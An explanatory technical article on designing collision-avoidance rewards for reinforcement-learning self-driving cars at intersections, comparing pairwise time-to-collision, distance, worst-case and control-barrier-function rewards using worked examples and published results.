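# Collision avoidance at intersections as a reinforcement-learning objective: rewards defined on pairs of vehicles

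## Intersections and the reinforcement-learning terms needed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Engineers use this method, mostly in simulators, to teach self-driving cars to cross intersections without hitting anything. One way to define the safety objective is to score each nearby vehicle separately, with one penalty for hitting an oncoming van, for example, and another for hitting a taxi on the cross street. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car along these lines at the University of Waterloo and ranked safety above traffic rules and comfort. The car that the program learns to drive is usually called the ego vehicle, and any other vehicle it takes into account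 is a surrounding vehicle.

### Why intersections are hard

On an open road, most of the danger is ahead of or behind the ego vehicle in its own lane. At an intersection, any two crossing paths share a patch of road, called their conflict zone, which the two vehicles must not occupy at the same time. Right-of-way rules determine who should go first, but drivers misjudge or ignore them. A turning car may have to cross one stream of traffic and join another within a few seconds, while buildings and parked vans hide part of both.

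Traffic lights take over much of this negotiation, so Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2021), in *A Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Autonomous Driving in Intersection Scenarios*, chose a crossing without lights to make the vehicles deal with each other. Lights help only as far as people obey them, though. Of the 4,204 people who died at US intersections with signals in 2022, 1,272 died in crashes that involved running a red light, according to *About Intersection Safety* by the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA).

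The Federal Highway Administration attributes roughly a quarter of US traffic deaths and about half of traffic injuries to intersections. Its count for 2022, which includes crashes at driveways, is 12,036 deaths out of 42,514, or 28 percent. Newer figures in the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* count vehicles instead of people. Of the vehicles in injury crashes, 55 percent were in crashes at an intersection or related to one, as were 30 percent of those in fatal crashes. In fatal crashes involving one or two vehicles, 4,039 vehicles were turning left and 469 were turning right, though these counts are not adjusted for how often drivers make each turn. In South Carolina, failing to yield and disregarding signals or signs account for more than 57 percent of the intersection crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, according to the state transportation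 department's *South Carolina Strategic Highway Safety Plan*. Those are mostly failures to decide correctly when to go, a decision that a learned driving program also has to make.

### A left turn as a Markov decision process

For example, the ego vehicle is on a minor road and is about to turn left onto a major road at a crossing without traffic lights, in a country that drives on the right. An oncoming car on the minor road is going straight, so the turn cuts across its path. A second car approaches from the right on the major road, also going straight, in the lane the ego vehicle will turn into. The ego vehicle has to yield to both cars.

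The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) write its five parts as $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, R, \gamma)$ in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*.

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states. A state describes the positions, headings and speeds of the three cars at one moment. "Markov" means that the state contains all the information relevant to what happens next, so knowing how the cars got there adds nothing. A state with positions but no speeds would not be Markov, since a car 20 metres away might be parked or might arrive in a second and a half.

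$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. Bouton and colleagues fix the ego vehicle's path in advance and let it choose among four accelerations, from −4 m/s² (hard braking) to 2 m/s². Li and Czarnecki use nine actions: three strengths of braking, three of accelerating, holding speed, and changing lanes to the left or right.

The transition model $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Most of the uncertainty comes from other people. In the simulator of Bouton and colleagues, the ego vehicle moves exactly as commanded, while the other car follows a rule-based driver model with random noise added to its acceleration. The noise has a standard deviation of 2 m/s², half the ego vehicle's maximum deceleration, so the oncoming driver may or may not slow down for the ego vehicle.

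$R(s,a)$ is the reward. Liu and colleagues, for example, give 150 points for getting through the intersection, −350 for a collision and −150 for running out of time. For the left turn, a simpler reward of −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else is enough.

The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and one-second steps, a crash with a reward of −1 that is three seconds away counts as $-0.9^3$, or about −0.73.

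A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, and the point of the whole exercise is to find a good one. The tool for this is the Q-function. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following some policy from then on. If that later policy is the best possible one, the result is the optimal Q-function $Q^*$, and a car that always picks the action with the highest $Q^*$ drives optimally, as the reward measures it. $Q^*$ satisfies the Bellman equation:

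$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \right]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the car's best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states.

In an invented example, the ego vehicle is stopped at the line and could go. With probability 0.8 the oncoming driver slows and the turn ends safely, for a value of 0. With probability 0.2 the driver keeps coming, and the ego vehicle is in the conflict zone, where even its best action (say, accelerating out) has a value of −0.5. Going is worth $0 + 0.9 \times (0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times (-0.5)) = -0.09$. Waiting is worth 0, so the car waits. It will keep waiting as long as going carries any risk, because this reward includes nothing for getting across. Real systems therefore need objectives besides safety.

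### Approximating the Q-function with a network

If the states are few enough to list, a computer can solve the Bellman equation by value iteration. It fills a table with guesses, then repeatedly replaces each entry with the right-hand side of the equation until the values converge. Positions and speeds are continuous, so a table of them quickly becomes too large. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network $Q(s,a;\theta)$, which takes the state as input and estimates the value of each action. The network's adjustable weights are $\theta$.

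Training needs no formula for $T$. The car drives in the simulator and records samples $(s,a,r,s')$: state, action, reward, next state. For each sample the training program compares the network's estimate with a target built from the Bellman equation, and adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference:

$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2$$

Suppose the network's estimate of the value of going is −0.02, and in this sample the oncoming driver did not slow. The target is $0 + 0.9 \times (-0.5) = -0.45$, so the estimate moves down a little. In most other samples the driver slows and the estimate moves back up. Over many samples it should settle near −0.09. Two additions, which Bouton and colleagues credit to Mnih and colleagues, make the process steadier. With experience replay, the program stores old samples and trains on random draws from them. With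 a target network, it computes the targets using a separate copy of the network that changes less often.

Li and Czarnecki point out that a deep Q-network is not guaranteed to converge to the true values, and they report that learned Q-functions are very inaccurate in practice. This matters for collision avoidance because crashes are rare in the samples once the car drives tolerably well, and the choice between going and waiting can depend on a difference as small as that between −0.09 and 0.

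### When a building hides a car

If a building on the right-hand corner hides the car on the major road from the ego vehicle, the true state still includes that car, but the ego vehicle receives only an observation that omits it. The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

The textbook remedy is for the car to keep a belief, which is a probability for each state the scene might be in, and update it with every new observation. Bouton and colleagues train five recurrent neural networks, which carry memory from one step to the next, to predict what is behind the obstacle. They treat the spread of the five predictions as the belief. New cars appear at a constant rate in their simulator, so the estimated chance of a hidden car rises the longer the view stays blocked. Visible cars in the simulator are also uncertain, because measurement error grows with distance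 and the simulated sensors miss a target with probability 0.1.

Planning over all possible beliefs is generally intractable, so Bouton and colleagues take a shortcut called QMDP. They compute the Q-function as if the car could see everything, then average it over the belief:

$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)\, b(s)$$

If there is a 30 percent chance of a car behind the building, and going is worth −0.5 with the car there and 0 without it, then the expected value of going is −0.15. The formula assumes that all uncertainty will vanish at the next step. It therefore gives no value to gathering information, so a car that plans this way will never creep forward just to look past the corner, as a careful human driver does. Bouton and colleagues reply that their car gets a better view anyway as it moves towards its goal, and the shortcut worked well enough in their simulations. Their argument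 seems plausible for a car that is already moving, but less so for one waiting at a blind corner.

### Splitting the scene into pairs

So far the state has been one undivided thing. Li and Czarnecki split it into parts:

$$s = (s_e, s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_m)$$

Here $s_e$ describes the ego vehicle, and $s_i$ gives surrounding vehicle $i$'s position, speed and heading relative to the ego vehicle, its distance to the intersection, its turn signal, whether it has priority, and a few other items. The number of places for surrounding vehicles, $m$, is 2 in the left turn and 32 in the experiments. If more than 32 vehicles are present, the program keeps the nearest 32, and if there are fewer, a flag marks the empty places.

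A state made of separate variables like this is called a factored state. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, define the scope of a function, which is the most important definition for pairwise rewards. Let $\mathbf{X}$ be the set of all state variables and $\mathbf{C}$ a subset of them. A real-valued function $f$ has scope $\mathbf{C}$ if its value depends only on the variables in $\mathbf{C}$. Li and Czarnecki call a function locally scoped if it depends on only a subset of the state variables. A pairwise reward is a locally scoped reward that depends only on the states of the ego vehicle and one surrounding vehicle, $(s_e, s_i)$.

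Guestrin and colleagues use the running example of a system administrator who looks after a ring of computers and earns money at every step for each machine that works. The total reward is the sum of these payments, and each payment has a scope of one variable because it depends on one machine. But a failure makes a neighbouring machine more likely to fail. In one version, a working machine has a 95 percent chance of still working at the next step if its neighbour is up, and a 47.5 percent chance if its neighbour is down. The administrator's future income from machine 3 therefore depends on machine 2, and through it on machine 1. A Q-function measures this long-run income, so even the part that comes from one machine depends on other machines.

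Traffic has the same structure. Whether the ego vehicle hits the oncoming car depends only on those two vehicles, but what the oncoming car does next may depend on a third. In the left-turn example, the oncoming car also has to cross the major road, so it will probably brake for the car from the right. A learner given only the states of the ego vehicle and the oncoming car would have no information about why the oncoming car slowed down. Li and Czarnecki describe each pair as a small partially observable problem but ignore the partial observability, arguing that in some cases the other vehicles affect a pair only weakly. They offer this as a reasonable hypothesis, and acknowledge that it is difficult to state formally what "weakly" means or how it affects the values. The hypothesis is probably reasonable for a car turning right on the far side of the junction, but it seems riskier at a busy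 crossing where all the vehicles are reacting to each other.

Treating vehicles in pairs is a risk, but it leaves far fewer states when there are several other vehicles. Suppose each vehicle can have 50 positions, two metres apart along its path, and 10 speeds, which makes 500 combinations. With $m$ other vehicles, a joint state specifies the position and speed of all $m+1$ vehicles, including the ego vehicle, so there are $500^{m+1}$ joint states. Each pair consists of the ego vehicle and one other, so there are only $m$ pairs, each with $500^2$, or 250,000, states.

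| Surrounding vehicles | Joint states | Pairs | States over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250,000 | 1 | 250,000 |
| 5 | about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5 | 1.25 million |
| 32 | about 1.2 × 10⁸⁹ | 32 | 8 million |

Each extra vehicle multiplies the joint count by 500 and adds 250,000 to the pairwise one. Bouton and colleagues faced the same growth in practice, where a scene with the ego vehicle, one other car and one pedestrian had about 23 million states at steps of 2 m and 2 m/s. They solved that scene first and built up to bigger ones from it.

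A neural network has to respond correctly in 10⁸⁹ distinct joint states after training on a tiny fraction of them, though it doesn't need memory to list them all. Considering vehicles in pairs reduces the number of distinct situations. It also yields more training examples per second of driving, since a single moment with 32 vehicles in view supplies 32 examples of how to avoid hitting one.

An engineer still has to decide what to put into the reward. Collisions obviously belong there, but near misses may or may not, and a car can only learn to avoid what its reward penalises. The engineer also has to decide whether safety or traffic flow takes priority when the safest action is to wait at the line while traffic builds up behind, and how to tell whether the result works. Li and Czarnecki conclude that their car drives safely "most of the time", which is a fair description of a research prototype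 but far short of what a public road requires.

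## Defining the collision reward for one pair of vehicles

Li and Czarnecki penalise near misses as well as crashes. At every step, the ego vehicle's safety reward for surrounding vehicle $i$ is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the ego vehicle hits vehicle } i, \\ -1 & \text{if } \mathrm{TTC}_i < 3 \text{ s and } \mathrm{TTC}_i \text{ is still falling,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

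$\mathrm{TTC}_i$ is the time-to-collision, the time until the two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speed and path. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) traces this road-safety measure to Hayward in 1972.

The engineer ultimately cares about the collision condition. Crashes are rare in training, so the near-miss condition provides a more frequent signal, a technique called reward shaping. Three seconds leaves time to brake, since a car at 10 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² stops in 2.5 seconds.

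The penalty ends once time-to-collision stops falling, which happens when the car reacts firmly enough. Suppose the ego vehicle is closing on a slower car ahead, with gap $d$ and closing speed $v$, and brakes at a rate $b$. Differentiating the time-to-collision, $d/v$, shows that it rises only if $b > v^2/d$. Avoiding the crash takes half as much braking, $v^2/2d$. With a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 8 m/s, braking at 1.6 m/s² just avoids contact, but the penalty ends at once only if the car brakes harder than 3.2 m/s². The reward therefore favours early, firm braking over braking that is barely sufficient, which is arguably what a passenger would want.

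Oddly, the formula gives a near miss the same penalty as a crash. A crash ends the training episode for that pair, so it incurs the penalty of 1 only once, while a near miss incurs it at every step it lasts. Most crashes follow several steps of near miss, so an encounter that ends in a crash usually has a larger total penalty than one that doesn't, but the formula does not guarantee this.

The published formula is also a simplification. Li and Czarnecki explain in a footnote that they calculate time-to-collision crudely and set the reward to 0 when the estimate is too inaccurate to use. They leave the details to the source code, so anyone who programs the reward from the formula alone will train a somewhat different driving policy.

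### The state of a pair

The network learns this reward from a description of the two vehicles. Li and Czarnecki describe the ego vehicle by its speed, its distance to the intersection, whether it is already inside the intersection, and whether there is a lane to its left or right. Their description of the other vehicle includes the time-to-collision, so the network does not have to compute it from positions and speeds.

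It also includes one of seven labels for how the other vehicle's route relates to the ego vehicle's: "crossing", "merge", "ahead", "behind", "left", "right" or "irrelevant". In the left turn from the previous section, the oncoming car is labeled "crossing" because the two routes intersect. The car from the right is labeled "merge" because both vehicles will end up in the same lane. A car that the ego vehicle follows is labeled "ahead".

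Position and speed are not enough to tell whether another car is dangerous, because that also depends on where it is going. The labels also take the place of a map, so a network that has learned how to respond to a "crossing" car can do the same at a junction of a different shape. The car that Li and Czarnecki trained managed a ring road that was not in its training. The main weakness is that the labels depend on the other driver's intended route, which a simulator records but a real car has to estimate from the turn signal and the lane.

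The safety learner does not receive the right-of-way variable, because Li and Czarnecki want it to learn generic collision avoidance and leave yielding to a separate objective for traffic rules. They have a good reason, since a car that has learned to rely on its priority is at risk when someone runs a red light. But priority also helps predict what other drivers will do, because simulated drivers on the minor road usually give way. Without the variable, the pairwise Q-function averages over drivers who will stop and drivers who will not, so it probably overstates the danger when the ego vehicle has priority and understates it when the other vehicle does.

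### A crossing with three cars

In an invented example, three cars approach an intersection, each at 10 m/s. The ego vehicle is driving straight on and is 28 m from the conflict zone. Car A is approaching from the right and is 29 m from the zone. Car B is behind car A in the same lane and is 60 m from the zone. Each car is 4.5 m long and 2 m wide, so the conflict zone is a square with 2 m sides.

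If no vehicle changes speed, the ego vehicle enters the zone after 2.8 seconds and car A hits it after 2.9 seconds. Time-to-collision with car A is therefore 2.9 seconds and falling, and Li and Czarnecki's reward for that pair is −1. The ego vehicle's rear bumper leaves the zone after 3.45 seconds, before car B arrives after 6 seconds, so the reward for the pair with car B is 0.

Gentle braking solves the problem. At 2 m/s², the ego vehicle stops after

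$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 2} = 25 \text{ m},$$

which is 3 m short of the zone. The penalty carries on for a while after the braking starts, though. One second in, the ego vehicle is 19 m from the zone and still doing 8 m/s. At that speed it would arrive in 2.4 seconds, while car A is still crossing, so the formula still predicts a crash. The prediction clears only after about 1.3 seconds of braking. For all of that time the car is doing the right thing and losing a point at every step.

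### Crashes only, or closeness too

The simplest alternative is to drop the near-miss condition and set the reward to $-x$ for a collision and 0 for everything else. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found many driving projects that do this. This reward needs no threshold or forecast, and it penalises exactly what the vehicles should avoid. In the three-car example, it is 0 for both pairs until the moment of impact.

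The review criticizes the collision penalty for two reasons. The penalty is the same for a gentle bump as for a high-speed crash, and it doesn't distinguish a drive with many near misses from a careful one. One way to fix the first problem is to increase the penalty with the ego vehicle's speed $v$, as in $-x(v^2 + 0.5)$. The penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is then 67 times the penalty at 1 m/s. For the second problem, the review recommends keeping the collision penalty and adding a term that varies continuously with risk.

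Distance is the easiest such term to compute. Xie and Liu (2026), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, charge the ego vehicle for each surrounding vehicle at distance $d_i$ by

$$-\frac{100}{d_i^2 + 0.01}.$$

They treat cars as points and count any distance under 0.5 m as a collision. At 0.5 m, the penalty is about 385. If we also treat the cars in the example as points, car A is $\sqrt{28^2 + 29^2} \approx 40$ m from the ego vehicle and its penalty is 0.06. Car B is 66 m away and its penalty is 0.02. The penalties differ by only 0.04, although one car is about to hit the ego vehicle and the other will miss it by a wide margin.

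The problem is worse when the ego vehicle brakes properly. It stops 3 m short of the crossing, and a second later car B drives past in front of it. At that instant the distance penalty is about 11, far higher than it ever was for car A, though the ego vehicle is stationary and nobody is in danger. Training with this penalty encourages the ego vehicle to wait further back than it needs to.

Even so, a distance reward can produce decent driving in a simple setting. In Xie and Liu's simulated crossing without lights, four surrounding cars drive straight at constant speed, and a second term rewards the ego vehicle for keeping to 5 m/s. A numerical optimiser that searched directly for the best sequence of actions under this reward avoided collisions from all 4,500 starting positions. The four learning algorithms they compared crashed 1, 20, 26 and 79 times in 20,000 test runs each, with the deep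 Q-network crashing most often. Because the optimiser avoided every crash under the same reward, these crashes came from imperfect learning and not from the reward. Surrounding drivers who change speed would be a harder test of the reward.

### Measuring time instead of distance

Abouelazm and his co-reviewers prefer time-to-collision to distance. They argue that a small time-to-collision nearly always requires an immediate response, while a small distance often does not, as with the waiting car above.

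Li and Czarnecki's version switches between 0 and −1 at three seconds. Others make the penalty grow as the time shrinks. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?*, pay

$$-2\, e^{-\mathrm{TTC}/3}$$

for each pair of vehicles within a set radius, and a further −50 for a collision. At 2.9 seconds the near-miss penalty is 0.76, and at one second it is 1.43. There is no cliff at three seconds, so the learner gets a little information from every change in speed. The price is that the penalty never quite reaches zero for a pair on course to touch, however distant the contact.

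*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) uses time-to-collision differently, as a multiplier on the reward for progress along the route. The multiplier stays between 0.1 and 1, so a risky approach reduces the reward for progress but never makes it negative. A collision replaces the whole return over a 3.2-second stretch with −5, and the reward also subtracts a penalty when the time-to-collision is nearly critical.

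How to calculate the time is less obvious than it looks. *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025) defines it as the distance between two vehicles divided by the difference between their speeds:

$$\mathrm{TTC} = \frac{d}{|v_1 - v_2|}.$$

Dividing the gap by the difference in speed gives the right time-to-collision when one car follows another, but it can fail completely at a crossing. Suppose the ego vehicle and car A are both travelling at 10 m/s and will crash in three seconds. The difference in their speeds is zero, so the computed time-to-collision is infinite.

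Yu and colleagues also divide distance by $|v_i - v_j|$, which they call relative velocity. If we read the two $v$'s as vectors, car A gets a sensible result, with a relative speed of 14.1 m/s and a time of 2.9 seconds. But car B gets 4.7 seconds and a penalty of 0.42 because the formula treats the vehicles as heading straight at each other, even though car B never comes within 20 m of the ego vehicle.

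A cleaner measure for crossing paths is the gap between the two vehicles' arrival times at the conflict point, where the paths meet. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses this measure for merging traffic. Each vehicle's arrival time is its distance to the conflict point divided by its speed, and the reward is higher for larger gaps. In the example, the gap is 0.1 seconds for car A and 3.2 seconds for car B, so the measure clearly distinguishes the two cars.

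### Severity, worst cases and hidden cars

Some rewards also try to measure how bad a crash would be. Li, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, wrote one for simulated drivers who look a few steps ahead and choose the best plan. For a forecast moment at which the rectangles around two vehicles overlap by an area $S$, the penalty is

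$$-\left(1 + S + \hat{w}\,|v_i v_j|\right),$$

and without overlap it is 0. The weight $\hat{w}$ sets how much speed counts. In the three-car example, with an invented weight of 0.01, the forecast for three seconds ahead has car A's front end one metre into the zone. The overlap is 2 m², the product of the speeds is 100, and the penalty is 4.

The formula gives the driver a reason to slow down even when a crash is unavoidable. But multiplying the two speeds is a strange choice, because the product is zero when the other vehicle is parked. The penalty for hitting a parked vehicle at 50 km/h is therefore no larger than the penalty for rolling into it.

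For near misses, Li, Yao and colleagues apply the same formula to a larger rectangle that includes a safety margin around each car. The margin is smaller for the driver with right of way, which makes that driver bolder. Their near-miss term therefore depends on right of way, which Li and Czarnecki deliberately excluded.

All of these formulas depend on a forecast of what the other car will do. Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning*, assume the worst instead. For each vehicle, they ask whether the ego vehicle could still stop before the conflict zone, or could leave it before the other vehicle arrives even if that vehicle accelerates as hard as it can. One of the two is enough:

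$$r_i = \max(R_{\text{stop}}, R_{\text{clear}}).$$

Both terms run from −1 to 0. If a full stop would leave the ego vehicle a distance $D$ from the zone, then $R_{\text{stop}}$ is 0 when $D$ is more than the distance $D_{\text{line}}$ from the stop line to the zone, and −1 when $D$ is less than a minimum $D_{\text{safe}}$ of 0.1 m. In between, it is

$$R_{\text{stop}} = -\left(\frac{D_{\text{line}} - D}{D_{\text{line}} - D_{\text{safe}}}\right)^2.$$

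$R_{\text{clear}}$ has the same shape but uses a time gap instead of the distance. It is 0 if the ego vehicle would leave more than 3 seconds before the other vehicle arrives, and −1 if the gap is under 0.1 seconds.

Suppose in the example that the stop line is 2 m before the zone and that the ego vehicle brakes at no more than 2 m/s². It can still stop with 3 m to spare, so the reward is 0 for both cars. At 26 m from the zone it could stop with only 1 m to spare, and the reward for car A is −0.28. At 25 m the reward is −1. The penalty takes effect within 0.3 seconds, at the point where the ego vehicle can no longer stop. Unlike time-to-collision, this reward does not penalize an approaching car that can still stop.

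The same reasoning applies when the view is blocked. Kamran and colleagues assume that an unseen car is at the edge of the sensors' view of the cross street, travelling at the speed limit. If a building hides everything more than 20 m from the conflict zone, the ego vehicle must be able to stop for, or get clear of, a car 20 m away. Bouton and colleagues weight a hidden car by the probability that it is there. The worst-case rule is more cautious, and it favours creeping forward at a speed from which the ego vehicle can stop.

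### Risk ellipsoids

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, surround the other vehicle with a field of risk that is 1 at its centre and fades with distance. If the vehicles are $d_x$ apart lengthways and $d_y$ apart sideways, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{\left(1 + u_x^{P_x} + u_y^{P_y}\right)^{P}}, \quad \text{where } u_x = (d_x - c_x)/r_x \text{ and } u_y = (d_y - c_y)/r_y.$$

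The distances $c_x$ and $c_y$ come from the sizes of the vehicles, and $r_x$ and $r_y$ are the extra clearances the engineer wants. The exponents set how sharply the risk decreases with distance. The lengthways distance gets the higher exponent for two cars in the same lane, and the sideways distance gets it for oncoming cars. A plain distance penalty can't make that distinction, so it treats an oncoming car in the next lane like a car just ahead.

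The team computes the penalty twice, once with fixed clearances of 2 m lengthways and 0.5 m sideways, and once with clearances that grow with speed. The speed-dependent clearances are adapted from responsibility-sensitive safety, a published set of rules for minimum safe distances.

For crossing vehicles, though, the reward uses time-to-collision instead of the speed-dependent ellipsoid. This is found by drawing a circle around each car and solving a quadratic equation for the moment when the circles touch, which avoids the problem with equal speeds. With 2.5 m circles centred 28 m and 29 m from the crossing point, the ego vehicle and car A touch after 2.5 seconds at their present speeds. (The paper uses the worst case, in which both cars accelerate, so its time is shorter.) The penalty is $-\log_{10}(\mathrm{TTC}/7)$, or 0.45 for 2.5 seconds, which a weight of 0.5 reduces to 0.22. For car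 B the equation has no solution, so the penalty is 0. The fixed ellipsoid adds practically nothing at 40 m.

### Control barrier functions

The most recent of these designs borrows from control theory. A control barrier function is a function $h$ of the state that is non-negative on a chosen set of safe states, together with a test that every action has to pass. In its simplest step-by-step form, the test is

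$$h(\text{next}) - h(\text{now}) + \alpha\, h(\text{now}) \ge 0,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In other words, the safety margin $h$ may shrink by at most a fraction $\alpha$ in one step. If $h$ starts at 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, it may fall to 9, then to 8.1, and so on, but never below zero. A vehicle that starts in the safe set and always passes the test stays there.

Engineers mostly use the test as a filter that corrects a dangerous action just before the car carries it out. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, turn it into a reward instead. They cover each vehicle with circles, and for a pair they define

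$$h = \text{distance between circle centres} - \text{sum of the radii},$$

taking the smallest value over all pairs of circles. They then estimate how much $h$ will change in the next 0.1 seconds, given the acceleration and steering that both vehicles have just chosen, and add the allowance $\alpha(h)$. The result, $\psi$, is negative if the test fails. The reward is

$$\rho(\psi) = -\min\left\{\max\left\{-\frac{\psi}{\psi_{\text{th}}},\, 0\right\},\, 1\right\},$$

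so it is 0 when the test succeeds and falls in proportion to the violation, down to −1 when the violation reaches the threshold $\psi_{\text{th}}$.

In the three-car example, with one 2.5 m circle per car and $\alpha = 0.05$, the margin for car A is 35.3 m and can shrink by at most 1.76 m per step without penalty. The cars approach each other at 14.1 m/s, or 1.41 m per step, so the test succeeds and the reward is 0. If neither car brakes, the penalty begins half a second later, when the margin has fallen to about 28 m.

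At steady speeds, the test is met when the margin divided by the closing speed is at least $0.1/\alpha$, which is 2 seconds here. In that case, the barrier reward is a time-to-collision threshold with correct geometry. It differs when a vehicle brakes or steers, because $\psi$ includes the action just chosen, so the car gets credit for braking in the same step. The credit is small, since a tenth of a second of braking changes the gap by about a centimetre.

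The reward depends on the other vehicle's action as well as the pair's state. Xu and Alrifaee can supply that action because every vehicle in their simulation is a learner whose action is available to the program. With human drivers, an engineer would have to measure or assume the other vehicle's action.

The safety guarantee is also lost when the filter becomes a reward, because a reward only discourages the actions that a filter would block. A margin based on distance alone is positive even for a car one metre from contact at 10 m/s, when no brakes could prevent the collision.

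At the starting moment, the rewards for the three-car example are as follows.

| Reward | Source of the formula | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash only | common practice | 0 | 0 |
| Inverse-square distance | Xie and Liu | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Time-to-collision under 3 s and falling | Li and Czarnecki | −1 | 0 |
| Exponential time-to-collision, along the paths | Yu and colleagues | −0.76 | 0 |
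| Overlap and speed, forecast 3 s ahead | Li and colleagues | −4 | 0 |
| Stop or clear | Kamran and colleagues | 0 | 0 |
| Ellipsoid and time-to-collision | Abouelazm and colleagues, 2025 | −0.22 | 0 |
| Barrier test | Xu and Alrifaee | 0 | 0 |

The reward sizes can't be compared between rows because each project scales its rewards differently. It is more useful to compare which rewards are zero. The stop-or-clear and barrier rewards are zero, so they allow the ego vehicle to keep going for a moment, while the time-to-collision rewards already favor braking.

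### Which reward trains the better driver

Xu and Alrifaee ran the most direct comparison. They trained small simulated vehicles to cross a four-way, multi-lane intersection, once with the barrier reward, once with a distance penalty and once with a time-to-collision penalty. The learning algorithm and the reward for progress stayed the same. They repeated the training over a range of thresholds for each reward, then scored each policy over 60 seconds of traffic: +1 for every vehicle that reached its exit, −1 for every collision, and a deduction for jerky driving.

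| Safety reward | Mean score over all settings | Standard deviation | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| Time-to-collision | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Distance | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 |

The barrier reward clearly needs less tuning, but it is less certain that it produces a better policy once the tuning is done. The best time-to-collision policy came within 0.8 points of the best barrier policy. It used the longest threshold tested, 6 seconds, so a longer one might have done better still. The best barrier policy was also at the edge of its tested range. Both of the other rewards used a distance penalty for the road edges, while the barrier reward used a barrier test, so some of the difference may come from how the rewards treat road edges rather than other vehicles.

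The score also combines exits and collisions, so a total of 8.5 could mean nine exits and no collisions, or fifteen exits and six collisions. Xu and Alrifaee do not report collisions separately. Their vehicles have a top speed of 1 m/s and brake at 5 m/s², so they can stop in 10 cm, which is less than their own wheelbase. A real car in town needs several car lengths to stop, so a barrier test that looks one tenth of a second ahead is likely to perform much worse there.

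Abouelazm and colleagues report collisions for their 2025 reward. They trained cars in the CARLA driving simulator on seven intersections without traffic lights and tested them on three others, at three levels of traffic. One version of the reward covered traffic rules, progress, driving style and comfort, and the full version added the risk term.

| Traffic density | Collisions without risk term | Collisions with it | Off-road without | Off-road with |
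|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% | 30.5% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

Collisions fell by an average of 21 percentage points compared with baseline rewards, a relative reduction of between 38 and 45 percent. The paper reports this as "21 percent fewer", but its table shows that the figure is in percentage points. Many of the cars that no longer hit anything drove off the road instead. At the highest density, collisions fell by 24 points and off-road exits rose by 13, which the paper describes as a necessary trade-off. More cars still reached their destination at that density, 48 percent against 36, so the risk term helped overall. It is unclear how much the ellipsoid contributed, because the risk term for crossing vehicles relies largely on time-to-collision and the experiment did not test the two parts separately.

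Kamran and colleagues compared their stop-or-clear reward with one that penalised only collisions. The collision-only car tended to drive fast towards blocked views and brake suddenly, while the stop-or-clear car slowed down earlier and stopped less often. The stop-or-clear car also succeeded more often in dense traffic, with severe obstructions, with noisy sensors and with a sensor range cut from 70 m to 40 m. Some of the difference in driving style could come from the cars' progress rewards, since one earned points for speed and the other mainly for finishing.

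All three experiments support a reward that reflects the risk of a crash before one happens. They don't show which formula is best, because each team tested its own design against simpler ones in its own simulator.

### How a near-miss term can go wrong

A near-miss term trains the car to keep some number out of a forbidden range, which is a proxy for the engineer's goal of fewer crashes.

A penalty based on time-to-collision misses tailgating. If the ego vehicle follows 2 m behind another car and both are travelling at 15 m/s, the closing speed is zero, time-to-collision is infinite and the penalty is 0. If the car in front then brakes at 6 m/s² and the ego vehicle does not slow down, they collide in 0.8 seconds. A penalty based on distance would penalize tailgating, but it would also penalize a car for waiting near others at a junction.

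Time-to-collision also gives no penalty for near misses at a crossing. If the ego vehicle in the example had been 36 m from the zone instead of 28 m, it would have arrived 0.05 seconds after car A left. At constant speeds the two vehicles would miss each other by half a metre, so the penalty would be 0, even though a slight error in the estimate of either speed would mean a crash.

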